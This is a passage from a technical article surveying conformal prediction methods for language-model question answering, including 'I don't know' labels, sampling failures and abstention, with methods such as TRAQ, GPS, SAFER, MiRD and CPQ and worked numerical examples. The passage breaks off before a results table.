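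The four GPT models never abstained, on either dataset or with any prompt, even though GPT-4.1 nano got only about 25% of the complete MedQA questions right when it had to reason step by step. This may be partly because OpenAI's interface returns probabilities only for the most likely tokens. If the right option is missing from that list on more than 10% of calibration questions, and the wrapper treats its probability as zero, the LAC threshold reaches its maximum of 1 and every option enters every set. That would also explain the prediction sets from GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini that contained every option.

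Machcha and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as an exception to the rule that larger sets go with lower accuracy, saying that its accuracy and LAC sets both grew when they added the "I don't know" option. Their tables only partly support this. On MedQA, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.7%, but the average LAC set shrank from 4.56 to 4.47 options, while the APS sets grew from 2.37 to 3.61. On AMBOSS, the LAC sets grew very slightly and accuracy fell very slightly. GPT-4.1 is unusual mainly because its LAC sets contained nearly all the options even though it answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

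Set size and abstention are also only loosely connected. In a pilot study for MedAbstain, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?*, measured the correlation between them at each of the five difficulty levels of AMBOSS. Larger APS sets correlated with more abstention at every level. Larger LAC sets did too when the models answered directly, but with step-by-step reasoning the correlation was slightly negative on the two easiest levels and zero on the third. Larger sets of both kinds correlated with lower accuracy throughout, so set size predicted mistakes more reliably than it predicted abstention.

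### A label that is correct when the model cannot answer

The wrapper can count "I don't know" as a hit only if that is the correct response to some of the calibration questions. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the questions that the model fails. It is a wrapper for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages of text that the system looks up. TRAQ first forms a prediction set of passages. For each passage in that set, it samples 30 answers, groups those with the same meaning, and keeps the groups that are frequent enough. The final set combines the answers from all the passages.

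TRAQ divides α between the two steps. If the passage set omits the relevant passage at most 4% of the time, and the answers generated from the relevant passage include no right answer at most 6% of the time, the final set lacks a right answer at most 10% of the time. This assumes that a right answer always appears among the 30 samples when the model has the relevant passage. Li and colleagues tested the method only on questions that met this assumption, 1,000 from each of four datasets. With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90%, the sets averaged 5.9 to 12.6 different answers, depending on the dataset.

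In an appendix, Li and colleagues address questions that do not meet the assumption. They trained a separate classifier to predict, from a question and its most relevant passage, whether GPT-3.5 could answer correctly. They used 6,899 examples for training and 1,725 each for validation and testing, and the classifier was right on 95% of the test examples.

Let u be the classifier's estimate of the probability that the model cannot answer. The wrapper uses it as follows:

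1. Collect m questions that the model failed and that played no part in training the classifier.
2. For each, compute 1 − u, the nonconformity score of "I don't know". It is low when the classifier expects a failure.
3. Set the threshold from these m scores in the usual way.
4. For a new question, add "I don't know" to the set if 1 − u is at or below the threshold.

This is split conformal prediction restricted to questions that the model cannot answer, so the earlier ranking argument applies. For a new question of this kind, the prediction set includes "I don't know" with probability at least 1−α. With 99 failed questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes the label whenever u is at least 0.30.

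The rule printed in the appendix instead takes the 90th smallest value of u itself and adds the label when u is above it. Only about 10% of the failed questions have such a high value, so the label would be missing from about 90% of the sets where it belongs. Li and colleagues report that the label appeared as often as required in their experiments, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the program.

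### Combining the two guarantees

Let r be the share of questions that the model can answer. The wrapper calibrates the ordinary answers on those questions alone, and the label on the rest, with the same α. A hit is a right answer in the set if the model can answer, and "I don't know" in the set if it cannot. The probability of a hit is

r × P(right answer in set, given that the model can answer) + (1−r) × P(label in set, given that it cannot).

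Both conditional probabilities are at least 1−α, so the total is at least

r(1−α) + (1−r)(1−α) = 1−α.

The printed proof has "≤" where this one has "at least", which would make 1−α an upper limit on coverage instead of a lower one. The argument is sound once the sign is reversed. It also works for any r, so the designer does not need to know how many questions the model can answer.

In a retrieval system, the classifier also needs the relevant passage, which the system may fail to find. Such failures use up part of the error rate α allowed for the label, as they do for the answers.

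Class-by-class calibration calibrates each kind of question separately, which gives a stronger guarantee than a single threshold. Suppose a model can answer 80% of questions. A wrapper with one common threshold could include a right answer for all of these and the "I don't know" label for only half of the others. Its coverage would still be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. Class-by-class calibration rules this out because the label has to appear in 90% of the sets for questions the model cannot answer.

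This requires more data. To find 300 failures, the designer has to check about 1,500 questions if the model fails on 20% of them, and about 15,000 if it fails on only 2%.

### Questions that nobody can answer and questions that this model cannot answer

In TRAQ, "I don't know" describes a particular model, so a question that gets this label may still have an answer. The label does not distinguish questions that another source could answer from questions that nobody can. The date of a minor medieval battle may be in any good history of the period even if GPT-3.5 cannot produce it, so a user who sees the label could reasonably try another source. No other source would help with a question about what Julius Caesar dreamed on the night before his death, because nobody knows.

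A question can also count as answerable under TRAQ's standards when a doctor would consider it unanswerable. GPT-4.1 chose the original exam answer for 69% of the MedQA questions with a missing detail, and a rule that compares answers with a key would count those questions as answerable. But annotators thought a clinician should abstain on most of the shortened questions they examined. The key gives the right answer to the complete question, and a model can match it by guessing the most common diagnosis.

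Sampling broadens the definition of "able to answer" even further. The two parts of the TRAQ guarantee can be combined only if a model counts as able to answer whenever its samples include a right answer. If each of 30 samples independently has a 10% chance of being right, at least one is right about 96% of the time, so the model usually counts as able to answer a question that it gets wrong nine times out of ten.

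Because the label depends on the model, the designer has to collect new calibration questions after replacing the model, changing the number of samples, or changing the rule for accepting an answer. The new system may be able to answer a question that the old one could not.

### How often the label appears when the model can answer

The guarantee only ensures that the "I don't know" label is in the prediction set when the model cannot answer. A wrapper could satisfy this part of the guarantee by putting the label in every set, even for questions the model can answer.

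Suppose that the model cannot answer 20% of questions. The label enters the sets for 90% of those, as promised, but also for 25% of the questions that the model can answer. For 100 typical questions, this gives:

| | Label in the set | Label not in the set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can answer | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Model cannot answer | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The "I don't know" label appears in 38% of prediction sets, and in more than half of those cases the model could have answered the question. This proportion can be higher with a better model. If only 5% of questions are beyond the model, and the label's rates on answerable and unanswerable questions stay the same, about 84% of the labels are on questions the model can answer.

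The absence of the label is more informative. In the table, the model can answer 60 of the 62 questions without it, or 97%.

How often the label appears unnecessarily depends on the classifier. If its estimates for the two kinds of question overlap heavily, a threshold loose enough to catch 90% of the failures also adds the label to many questions that GPT-3.5 answers correctly. The classifier's 95% accuracy does not rule this out, because if GPT-3.5 failed on only 5% of the questions, a classifier that always predicted success would be equally accurate but useless for placing the label. Li and colleagues therefore plotted the rate of unnecessary labels separately. A designer should measure this rate on questions like those users will ask.

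### Reading a set with both an answer and "I don't know"

Suppose a user receives the set {Canberra, "I don't know"}. If "I don't know" is never a correct answer, the user can ignore it, because the guarantee covers only the ordinary answers and the label appears only because the model gave it enough probability to pass the threshold.

If "I don't know" counts as the correct label when the model cannot answer, a set containing "Canberra" and "I don't know" means that either Canberra is right or the model was unable to produce a right answer. The 90% guarantee applies to this combined statement, not to Canberra alone.

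The table gives a rough estimate of how often a set contains a right answer. Of the 38 sets with the label, 18 are for questions the model cannot answer, and every ordinary answer in them is wrong. The other 20 are for questions it can answer. If 90% of those contain a right answer, 18 of the 38 sets do, or 47%. For sets without the label, the figure is 54 out of 62, or 87%. An answer that comes with "I don't know" therefore deserves much less trust, but discarding all such answers would lose 18 right ones in every 100 questions.

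A user who ignores the label loses the part of the guarantee that depends on it. The ordinary answers alone are guaranteed to include a correct one for only 90% of the questions the model can answer, which is 72% of all questions in this example. Treating every set that contains the label as an abstention causes the same problem as withholding any other sets, because all 10 permitted misses could be among the remaining 62 sets, or 16% of them.

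A wrapper can also decide for the user when to drop the ordinary answers and return only "I don't know". Each right answer it drops counts as a miss, but a second threshold can limit these misses. The designer calibrates this threshold on questions the model can answer, so that the wrapper drops the answers to at most 5% of them. If the ordinary answers also have an error level of 5%, a right answer still reaches the user for at least 90% of the questions the model can answer. How often the wrapper returns only "I don't know" for questions the model can't answer depends on how well the classifier distinguishes the two kinds of question.

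## Questions for which no sampled answer is right

A wrapper that builds its sets from sampled answers cannot return a right answer that the model never produced. Suppose the wrapper can sample at most 25 answers per question, and on 15% of questions none of the 25 is right. Even if it returned all 25 every time, its coverage would be 85%, so the minimum achievable error is 15%. A better score or threshold cannot lower this minimum, because it only changes which sampled answers the wrapper keeps.

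If the user sets α to 0.1, the wrapper has to abstain on some questions in a form that counts as a hit, such as the whole-space set (every possible answer) that Shahrokhi and colleagues use. The number of abstentions depends on how well the wrapper chooses the questions:

- If it abstains only where sampling fails, 5% of questions is enough. The misses fall from 15% to 10%.
- If it abstains at random, it has to give up on 33% of questions. It then misses on 15% of the other two thirds, which is 10% of the total.
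- If it applies one threshold to every question, it usually has to abstain on 100% of them.

More generally, let f be the share of questions on which sampling fails and p the share of abstentions that fall on such questions. Abstaining on a share a of all questions removes a × p of the misses, so the wrapper needs

f − a × p ≤ α, or a ≥ (f − α)/p.

If half of the abstentions are on questions where no sampled answer is right, the wrapper has to abstain on 10% of questions. These figures assume that it never discards a right answer it has sampled. If it does, it has to abstain on more questions.

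### Why one threshold can rule out every answer

When sampling produces no admissible answer to a calibration question, the wrapper has none to score. One solution is to record an infinite score, as *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) does.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If nine questions fail, their infinite scores take ranks 91 to 99 and the threshold is still finite. A tenth failure makes the threshold infinite. The wrapper then returns the whole answer space for every question, because no score can exceed the threshold.

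When sampling fails on 15% of questions, it fails on about 15 of the 99 calibration questions. The chance that it fails on nine or fewer is about 6%. In those cases the wrapper never abstains, and its coverage is at most 85%. Otherwise it abstains on every question. Coverage averaged over calibration samples is about 99%, so the guarantee holds, but no single wrapper behaves as the user intended. With 999 calibration questions, the wrapper almost always abstains on every question.

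If m of the n calibration questions fail, the smallest α that gives a finite threshold is (m+1)/(n+1). For 15 failures out of 99, this is 0.16. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, call this lower limit the minimum risk level but give it as m/(n+1), as does *Beyond Surface Statistics*. With 99 calibration questions, that formula would allow ten failures at α = 0.1, although their own calibration rule allows only nine. Shahrokhi and colleagues make a larger error in the text, where they put the limit at k failures (90 out of 99) instead of n − k (nine).

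An infinite threshold preserves the guarantee only if the wrapper returns the whole answer space. The sets in *Beyond Surface Statistics* contain only sampled answers, so coverage in the example would stay at 85%. The paper therefore limits its guarantee to values of α above the minimum.

### How the budget and the checking rule change the minimum

Drawing more answers lowers the minimum achievable error, but with diminishing returns. If each sample independently has a 10% chance of being admissible, all 25 samples fail about 7% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they all fail about 78% of the time. More samples therefore help with moderately hard questions but do little for those the model almost never gets right.

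*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) measured how often this happens on CoQA, a set of questions about passages the model can read. Qwen2.5-7B gave no admissible answer on 37.2% of questions with one sample and about 22.3% with 19 samples. Drawing more than 19 samples made little difference.

The rule for accepting an answer matters at least as much. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and two kinds of rule. One accepts an answer if a separate model rates its similarity to the answer key above a cutoff. The other, based on entailment, requires that one of the two texts imply the other and that neither contradict the other. The share of questions without an admissible answer was:

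| Llama-3.1 model and rule | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, similarity above 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 8B, similarity above 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 8B, similarity above 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| 8B, entailment | 17.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| 70B, entailment | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

With 20 samples and the entailment rule, the 8B model cannot quite achieve α = 0.1. It easily can with the loosest similarity rule, but perhaps only because that rule accepts wrong answers. Before increasing the number of samples to meet a target, a designer should check by hand which answers the rule accepts.

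### Four treatments of failed calibration questions

Researchers have handled failed calibration questions in four ways. For the example with 15% failures and α = 0.1, the results are:

| Treatment | Guarantee | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the question | 90% coverage where sampling succeeds | Coverage of all questions may be only 76.5% |
| Record an infinite score | 90% coverage of all questions, with whole-space sets as hits | The wrapper almost always abstains on everything |
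| Record the budget plus one as the number of samples needed | The same | The wrapper abstains on between 5% and 100% of questions, depending on how well it predicts failures |
| Set separate limits for sampling and filtering | One limit on sampling failures, another on right answers lost in filtering | A 10% limit on sampling failures is out of reach, so the user has to accept a higher one |

Dropping the questions for which no sampled answer is right is the simplest treatment, but its guarantee is the easiest to misread. A 90% guarantee then applies only to the 85% of questions where sampling succeeds, which amounts to 76.5% coverage over all questions. A user cannot tell whether a given question is in that 85%. TRAQ's main experiments were also restricted to questions where sampling succeeded.

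The SAFER paper compares its method with TRON, an earlier method that chooses the number of samples on the assumption that every calibration question eventually yields an admissible answer. Wang and colleagues kept questions for which sampling produced no admissible answer in the test set. With OpenChat-3.5 on TriviaQA, TRON's samples contained no admissible answer for more than 6% of questions, although the limit was set at 3%.

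### Conformal Language Modeling

Much of the work on sampled sets starts from *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), by Quach and colleagues. As Shahrokhi and colleagues describe it, the method builds each set one answer at a time:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Add it to the set if its quality score passes a threshold and it is not too similar to an answer already there. The quality score can be the answer's log probability, adjusted for length.
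3. Stop when a confidence score for the whole set passes another threshold, or when the budget runs out.

The method chooses the three thresholds with a procedure called Learn-Then-Test. For each combination of thresholds, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds α, and it accepts the combination only if the calibration results would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. With probability at least 1−δ over calibration samples, the resulting wrapper has long-run coverage of at least 1−α. This guarantee is stricter than the ordinary one on average coverage.

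Abstention is all or nothing. If some combination passes the test, the wrapper never abstains. If none does, it abstains on every question.

Shahrokhi and colleagues ran the method with GPT-4o-mini on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, with a budget of 25 and δ = 0.05. They repeated each experiment 100 times with different calibration samples. At α = 0.10 and 0.15, the wrapper abstained on every question in every trial. At α = 0.20, three of its four variants had an average abstention rate of 92%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, which is what complete abstention in 92 trials and none in the other eight would produce. At α = 0.25, one trial in 100 ended in abstention.

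The results fit a sampling failure rate of about 19% better than the roughly 15% implied by the paper, which reports that GPT-4o-mini finds a right answer within 25 samples on about 85% of these problems. At a 15% failure rate, an α slightly above 0.15 might be achievable. Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute the gap between that figure and the results to filters that reject right answers. But the fourth variant has no such filter, and it still abstained in 90 of 100 trials at α = 0.20. With 1,250 calibration problems, that would be very unlikely if sampling failed on only 15% of them.

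### Predicting how many samples a question needs

Shahrokhi and colleagues' method, Generative Prediction Sets (GPS), can abstain on individual questions. It predicts how many samples a question needs and abstains when that number exceeds the budget.

For each calibration question, the wrapper records K, the number of samples up to and including the first admissible one. If none of the M samples in the budget is admissible, it records M+1. A separate predictor, trained on other questions, estimates f̂(x), the chance that a single answer to question x is admissible. If that estimate is right and the samples are independent, k samples all fail with probability (1 − f̂(x))^k. The smallest k that brings this probability down to α is

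q̂(x) = ⌈ln α / ln(1 − f̂(x))⌉.

The predictor may be wrong, so conformal calibration corrects it. The nonconformity score of a calibration question is max(0, K − q̂(x)), the number of samples it needed beyond the prediction. The wrapper takes the usual threshold Q from these scores and adds it to each new prediction:

K̂(x) = q̂(x) + Q.

If K̂(x) is at most M, the wrapper draws that many answers and returns all the distinct ones. Otherwise it returns the whole space. For α = 0.1, M = 25 and Q = 3, this gives:

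| Estimated chance that one answer is right | Predicted number q̂ | Corrected number K̂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 7 | 7 samples |
| 0.20 | 11 | 14 | 14 samples |
| 0.10 | 22 | 25 | 25 samples |
| 0.05 | 45 | 48 | Abstention |

Recording M+1 works because the exact number of samples makes no difference once it exceeds the budget. A question that would need 26 samples and one that would need 10,000 both require abstention. A failure that was correctly predicted also gets a score of zero. For example, when K is 26, the score is zero if q̂ is 45 but 25 if q̂ is 1.

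In the example with 15 failures among 99 calibration questions, suppose the predictor gives six of the failures a number above 25. Then only nine failures can have large scores, which is the most the threshold allows. If the predictor gives every question the same low number, all 15 failures have large scores. The corrected number then exceeds the budget for every question, so the wrapper abstains on all of them, as it would with infinite scores.

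### What the predictor achieved on MATH

GPS-HS, the better version of GPS, feeds a language model's internal activations for the question into a small neural network. GPT-4o-mini's activations are not public, so Shahrokhi and colleagues used those of Phi-2, a much smaller open model. They trained the network on 2,500 MATH problems and split another 2,500 between calibration and testing. To match the stricter guarantee of Conformal Language Modeling, they ran GPS at a lower error level, for example 0.0814 instead of 0.10.

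The paper defines non-abstention coverage as the share of all questions on which the wrapper answers and its set contains a right answer. This equals overall coverage minus the abstention rate. Calculated that way, the results for GPS-HS were:

| α | Abstention | Set with a right answer | Set without one | Samples per answered question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29% | 64% | 7% | 21 |
| 0.15 | 16% | 72% | 12% | 19 |
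| 0.20 | 7% | 76% | 17% | 15 |
| 0.25 | 3% | 75% | 22% | 11 |

The paper's own column lists 69% for α = 0.10, which does not fit the column's definition, since overall coverage was 93% and the abstention rate was 29%. The discrepancy shrinks to one percentage point at α = 0.20.

At α = 0.10, GPS-HS gave sets with a right answer on 64% of problems and abstained on 29%, while Conformal Language Modeling answered none. If sampling fails on 15% to 19% of problems, a predictor that abstained only on those problems would need to abstain on 7% to 11% of all problems to meet the adjusted error level, and one that abstained at random would need to abstain on 46% to 57%. GPS-HS's rate lies between these ranges, so it abstained on many problems where sampling fails but also on solvable ones. A simpler version that used only the log probability of the question abstained on everything at α = 0.10.

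Among the problems the method answered at α = 0.10, about 90% of the sets contained a right answer, but each set held about 21 candidate solutions. A set that large may suit a programmer who can test every candidate, but it is little use to someone who wants the answer to a mathematics problem.

The results were weaker on other data. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with only 150 training examples for the predictor, GPS-HS abstained on every task at α = 0.10 and on 27% of tasks at α = 0.25. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, it abstained on 76% at α = 0.10 and had 99% coverage, when about 93% would have been enough. The predicted numbers are whole numbers and probably small for most of these problems, so a slight change in the threshold can make GPS-HS abstain on many more questions.

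GPS decides whether to abstain before it samples any answers. This avoids sampling on questions where no sampled answer is likely to be right, and lets the wrapper request all the samples for a question at once. But the decision can't use information in the samples. If 25 answers all differ, the right one may well be outside the sample, and a missing-mass estimate could take that into account.

### A sampling budget with a confidence bound

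SAFER sets one limit, α, on sampling failures and another, β, on right answers lost in filtering. It appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. The procedure is:

1. For each calibration question, draw M answers. For every budget s up to M, count the questions with no admissible answer among the first s.
2. Turn each count into an upper bound on the true failure rate with the Clopper–Pearson method. The bound is the highest rate at which so few failures would still occur with probability δ, usually 5%.
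3. Choose the smallest s whose bound is at most α. If the bound for M is still above α, abstain from the whole task.
4. Using only the calibration questions with an admissible answer among the first s, set a cutoff for the uncertainty of an answer, so that filtering removes every admissible answer on at most a share β of such questions.
5. For a new question, draw s answers and keep those at or below the cutoff.

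Trying many budgets does not weaken the first bound, because an extra sample can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is stricter than the rule for infinite scores. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, it allows at most four sampling failures instead of nine. With 1,000 questions, it allows about 84 instead of 99. In return, the limit on sampling failures holds for at least 95% of calibration samples, not just on average.

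If sampling fails on at most a share α of questions, and filtering loses the right answers on at most a share β of the rest, the total error is at most

α + (1−α)β = α + β − αβ.

Wang and colleagues tested this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the limit is 14.5%, and the models' average errors were between 12.5% and 13.8%. They set α to 0.25 on CoQA, where sampling failed more often. With β = 0.10, the limit is 32.5%, and the errors were between 27.4% and 31.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, filtering at β = 0.10 reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

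The proof does not establish the paper's claim that the combined limit also holds for at least 95% of calibration samples, because the filtering step limits the error only on average over calibration samples. The results also cast doubt on the claim. For OpenChat-3.5 on TriviaQA with β = 0.40, the error averaged 42.3% against a limit of 43%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points between trials, so a sizeable share of the trials probably exceeded the limit.

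### Reporting the risk of sampling failure

MiRD, short for miscoverage risk decomposition, also separates the two kinds of error but does not abstain. The user fixes the budget, and the method estimates how often sampling will fail. The total error is

P(sampling fails) + P(sampling succeeds) × P(filtering removes every right answer, given that sampling succeeds).

If m of n calibration questions fail, MiRD uses (m+1)/(n+1) as the limit on the first term. This is also the smallest α with a finite threshold. With 15 failures out of 99, this limit is 16%. If filtering has an error level of 10%, the limit on the total error is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.10, or 24.4%.

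Hu and colleagues compared this estimate with actual failure rates on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, which they randomly split into calibration and test halves 500 times. For Llama-3.1-8B with five samples and the similarity cutoff of 0.6, the average failure rate was 4.86% and the average estimate was 4.91%. With the entailment rule and 20 samples, the average failure rate was 10.73% and the average estimate was 10.74%.

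The close match is mostly arithmetic, because over many random splits the average failure rate is the same in both halves, and the formula adds less than 1/4,001. The estimate from a single calibration sample can easily be too low. With four failures out of 99, MiRD's estimate is 5%, while the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 9%. A designer who has only one calibration sample and wants protection against an unrepresentative one should use the larger figure.

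For filtering, MiRD keeps the failed calibration questions and scores their reference answers. This generally requires the strong assumption that scores of reference answers behave like scores of right answers sampled from the model. Exchangeability of the questions does not ensure that this assumption holds.

The score used in the experiments avoids this problem. It is one minus the share of samples with the same meaning as the answer. When sampling fails, no sample matches the reference answer, so its score is 1, the maximum. Including these maximum scores can only raise the threshold compared with calibrating on successful questions alone. A higher threshold can only enlarge the sets, so coverage where sampling succeeds is at least as high.

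The answer sets may grow until filtering removes nothing. Suppose 15 of 99 calibration questions have no correct sampled answer and the filtering error level is 10%. The 90th smallest score is then 1, so the wrapper keeps every sampled answer and the error stays at the original 15%.

### Abstaining from a task or from a question

The SAFER paper says that the model abstains from a question when none of its M answers is admissible, and that SAFER abstains when no budget meets the limit. A user could observe only the second kind of abstention, because recognising the first requires the answer key, which a deployed wrapper does not have. If SAFER finds a suitable budget, it never declines a question for lack of a right answer, though filtering may leave an empty set, which counts as a miss.

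Abstaining from the whole task is useful to a designer, who learns before deployment that the model cannot meet the error limit within the budget. It is a poor rule when some questions are much harder than others. Suppose 80% of the questions are about well-known history, where sampling never fails, and 20% are about minor medieval battles, where it fails on 75%. The overall failure rate is again 15%, so with α = 0.1 SAFER would abstain on the whole collection, including the easy 80%.

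If the designer calibrates the two topics separately, SAFER can accept the first and refuse the second. The abstention rate is then 20%, and every refusal is on a battle question. This requires enough calibration questions for each topic and a way to assign new questions to topics without seeing their answers. GPS decides whether to abstain on each question individually, but how well it chooses depends on the accuracy of its predictor.

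## A label for every answer not sampled

A wrapper has no way to check whether its sample contains a right answer, but it can add a label to the prediction set that stands for every answer not sampled. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) calls this label "Everything Else". Suppose a wrapper samples 20 answers to a question about the date of a minor medieval battle, and the answers include only three dates, 1214, 1217 and 1224. The set {1214, 1217, 1224, Everything Else} contains every possible date, so coverage for this question is 100%, but the label tells the user only that the right date may be missing from the list.

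Coverage is certain only because the set contains all the sampled dates as well as Everything Else. The set {1214, Everything Else} would miss the correct answer if the battle took place in 1217, because the model gave that date, so Everything Else doesn't include it.

The named dates can still help. If 15 of the 20 samples were 1214, a historian could check that year first, but a list of 20 different years would be hardly better than a blank. The guarantee is the same for both sets, because the label makes both of them hits. To judge the named dates, the user needs other information, such as how often the model gave each one.

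### Choosing the samples and the sets

Noorani and colleagues' method, Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ), makes two decisions for each question: how many answers to sample, and which of them to put in the set, with or without the label. It aims to minimise the average over questions of

λ × (1 if the set has the label, otherwise 0) + number of sampled answers in the set,

while keeping coverage at 1−α or more and the average number of samples at B or less. The constant λ is the cost of the label relative to that of one ordinary answer, and Noorani and colleagues make it very large. B limits the average over all questions, so one question can get more samples if another gets fewer.

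They solve the two decisions separately, for an ideal model whose answers have the same distribution as the right answers. If a question has only one right answer, such a model always gives it, which is unrealistic for ordinary factual questions. They use the solutions only to design the wrapper, and its guarantee does not depend on them.

For the ideal model, the expected missing mass after t samples is

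θ(t) = Σ p(y)(1 − p(y))^t,

where the sum runs over all answers. Each term is the chance that y is the right answer times the chance that all t samples miss it. One more sample lowers the missing mass by Σ p(y)²(1 − p(y))^t, which shrinks as t grows. The best policy is to continue sampling until the next sample would lower the missing mass by less than a cutoff, which is the same for every question. If the cutoffs differed, moving a sample from a question where it achieves little to one where it achieves more would improve the average.

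The effect depends on how widely the answers scatter:

| Cutoff | Two equally likely answers | 100 equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 samples, missing mass 0.06 | No samples, missing mass 1 |
| 0.005 | 7 samples, missing mass 0.01 | 69 samples, missing mass 0.50 |

When the sampling budget is small, the policy allocates samples to questions that a few samples can settle. As the budget grows, the cutoff falls and the harder question gets most of the samples.

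The rule for the sets follows from comparing costs. Each sampled answer costs 1 and adds its own probability to coverage, while the label costs λ and adds the missing mass. Because λ is very large, the best policy includes all the sampled answers to every question before it uses the label at all. It then adds the label where the missing mass is highest. A single threshold does this if the nonconformity scores are

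s(x, y) = 1 − p(y|x) for a sampled answer,

s(x, Everything Else) = 2 − missing mass.

Sampled answers score at most 1 and the label scores at least 1. With a threshold below 1, the sets are ordinary LAC sets without the label. With a threshold of 1.4, every set contains all its sampled answers, and it also contains the label when the missing mass is 0.6 or more. Under this rule, if the label appears in the set for any question, the wrapper keeps every sampled answer to all the other questions.

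### Estimating the missing mass from repeated answers

The model's probabilities are unknown, so the wrapper has to estimate the missing mass from the sample. It uses the Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of answers that occur exactly once divided by the number of samples. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his work with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park.

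Suppose ten samples give one answer six times, another twice, and two others once each. The estimated missing mass is 2/10. If we treat any one of the ten samples as the last one drawn, its answer is new exactly when it occurs only once among the ten. This is true of two samples, which suggests that the next answer would be new about 20% of the time.

Strictly, this argument applies to the missing mass after nine samples. According to *Forking* (2026), the expected share of t+1 samples whose answer occurs only once exactly equals the expected missing mass after t samples. As an estimate of the missing mass after all t+1 samples, this share is therefore slightly too high on average. After a single sample, the estimate is always 1.

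Good–Turing also has a formula for answers already seen, but it works badly for frequent ones. It gives the answer that occurred six times a probability of zero, because no answer occurred seven times. Noorani and colleagues instead scaled down the observed frequencies in their experiments to leave room for the missing mass. In the example, the frequencies of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08, leaving 0.2 for the missing mass. The four answers then score 0.52, 0.84, 0.92 and 0.92, and the label scores 1.8.

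Ten samples give only a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound by McAllester and Ortiz on the error of the Good–Turing estimate after N samples. With probability at least 1−γ, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N).

For ten samples and 95% confidence, the error bound is 1.7, which is useless because the missing mass never exceeds 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take about 2,600 samples. Actual errors are usually well below the bound, but few wrappers can practically draw more than a few dozen samples per question.

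The estimate also depends on how the wrapper groups answers. As *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out, counting paraphrases as separate answers increases the number of answers seen once, which raises the estimated missing mass. Merging answers that differ in meaning lowers both.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

The full procedure is:

1. On a separate batch of questions with known answers, choose the cutoff for sampling so that the average number of samples is at most B.
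2. For each calibration question, sample until the estimated benefit of another sample falls below the cutoff. The estimate is 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers that have occurred exactly twice.
3. Record the score of the right answer if it is in the sample. Otherwise record the score of the label.
4. Take the k-th smallest of the n scores as the threshold, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
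5. Sample answers to the new question in the same way, and return every sampled answer, and the label, that scores at or below the threshold.

The printed algorithm stops when the estimated change in missing mass is at or below a negative cutoff. This inequality seems to be reversed, because the change starts strongly negative and rises towards zero. Even with the inequality corrected, the algorithm would stop after one sample, because no answer can have occurred twice yet and the estimated benefit is therefore zero. A working version also needs a minimum number of samples.

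These details affect efficiency but not coverage. Every calibration question has a score, even if sampling failed, and a new question is a hit exactly when its score is at or below the threshold. The ranking argument for ordinary conformal prediction therefore applies unchanged. It requires only that the wrapper treat calibration and new questions alike and choose the cutoff using other data. A poor estimate of the missing mass cannot invalidate the coverage guarantee, but it can make the label appear much more often.

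### When the model repeats a wrong answer

Suppose a model gives the same wrong date for the battle ten times. No answer occurs exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero, although the right date is not in the sample. The estimate may still be accurate, because the model may give that date every time. Good–Turing estimates how likely the model's next answer is to be new. The user needs to know how likely the right answer is to be missing from the sample, and the two probabilities are equal only for the ideal model.

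On a calibration question like this, the label has a score of 2, the highest possible. Suppose again that sampling fails on 15 of 99 calibration questions and that α = 0.1. The other 84 scores are at most 1, so the 90th smallest score belongs to the failure with the sixth-highest estimate of missing mass. The wrapper adds the label to every question whose estimate is at least that high. With ten samples per question, three possible outcomes are:

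| Sixth-highest estimate among the failures | Questions that get the label |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | Those where at least six of the ten answers occur only once |
| 0.1 | Those where any answer occurs only once |
| 0 | All questions |

The last row applies whenever ten or more of the 15 failures have an estimate of zero. The wrapper then has to put the label on every question to cover enough of the confident mistakes, just as it does when ten failures have infinite scores. Estimating the missing mass therefore reduces abstention only if the model's answers usually vary when the right one is missing.

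### Experiments with CPQ

Noorani and colleagues tested CPQ on three tasks with two open models. Llama-3-8B answered 250 questions about identifying geometric shapes from drawing commands and 250 questions about dates. Mixtral-8x7B answered 300 word problems from GSM8K. In the main experiments, the researchers allowed an average of 30 samples per shape question, 20 per date question and 7 per word problem. They split each set of questions in half for calibration and testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

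They compared CPQ with Conformal Language Modeling and with SCOPE-Gen, a more sample-efficient variant by Kladny and colleagues. Neither has a label for unsampled answers, so the researchers added one, and limited CPQ to a similar average number of samples. The table shows how often the label appeared, with measured coverage in brackets:

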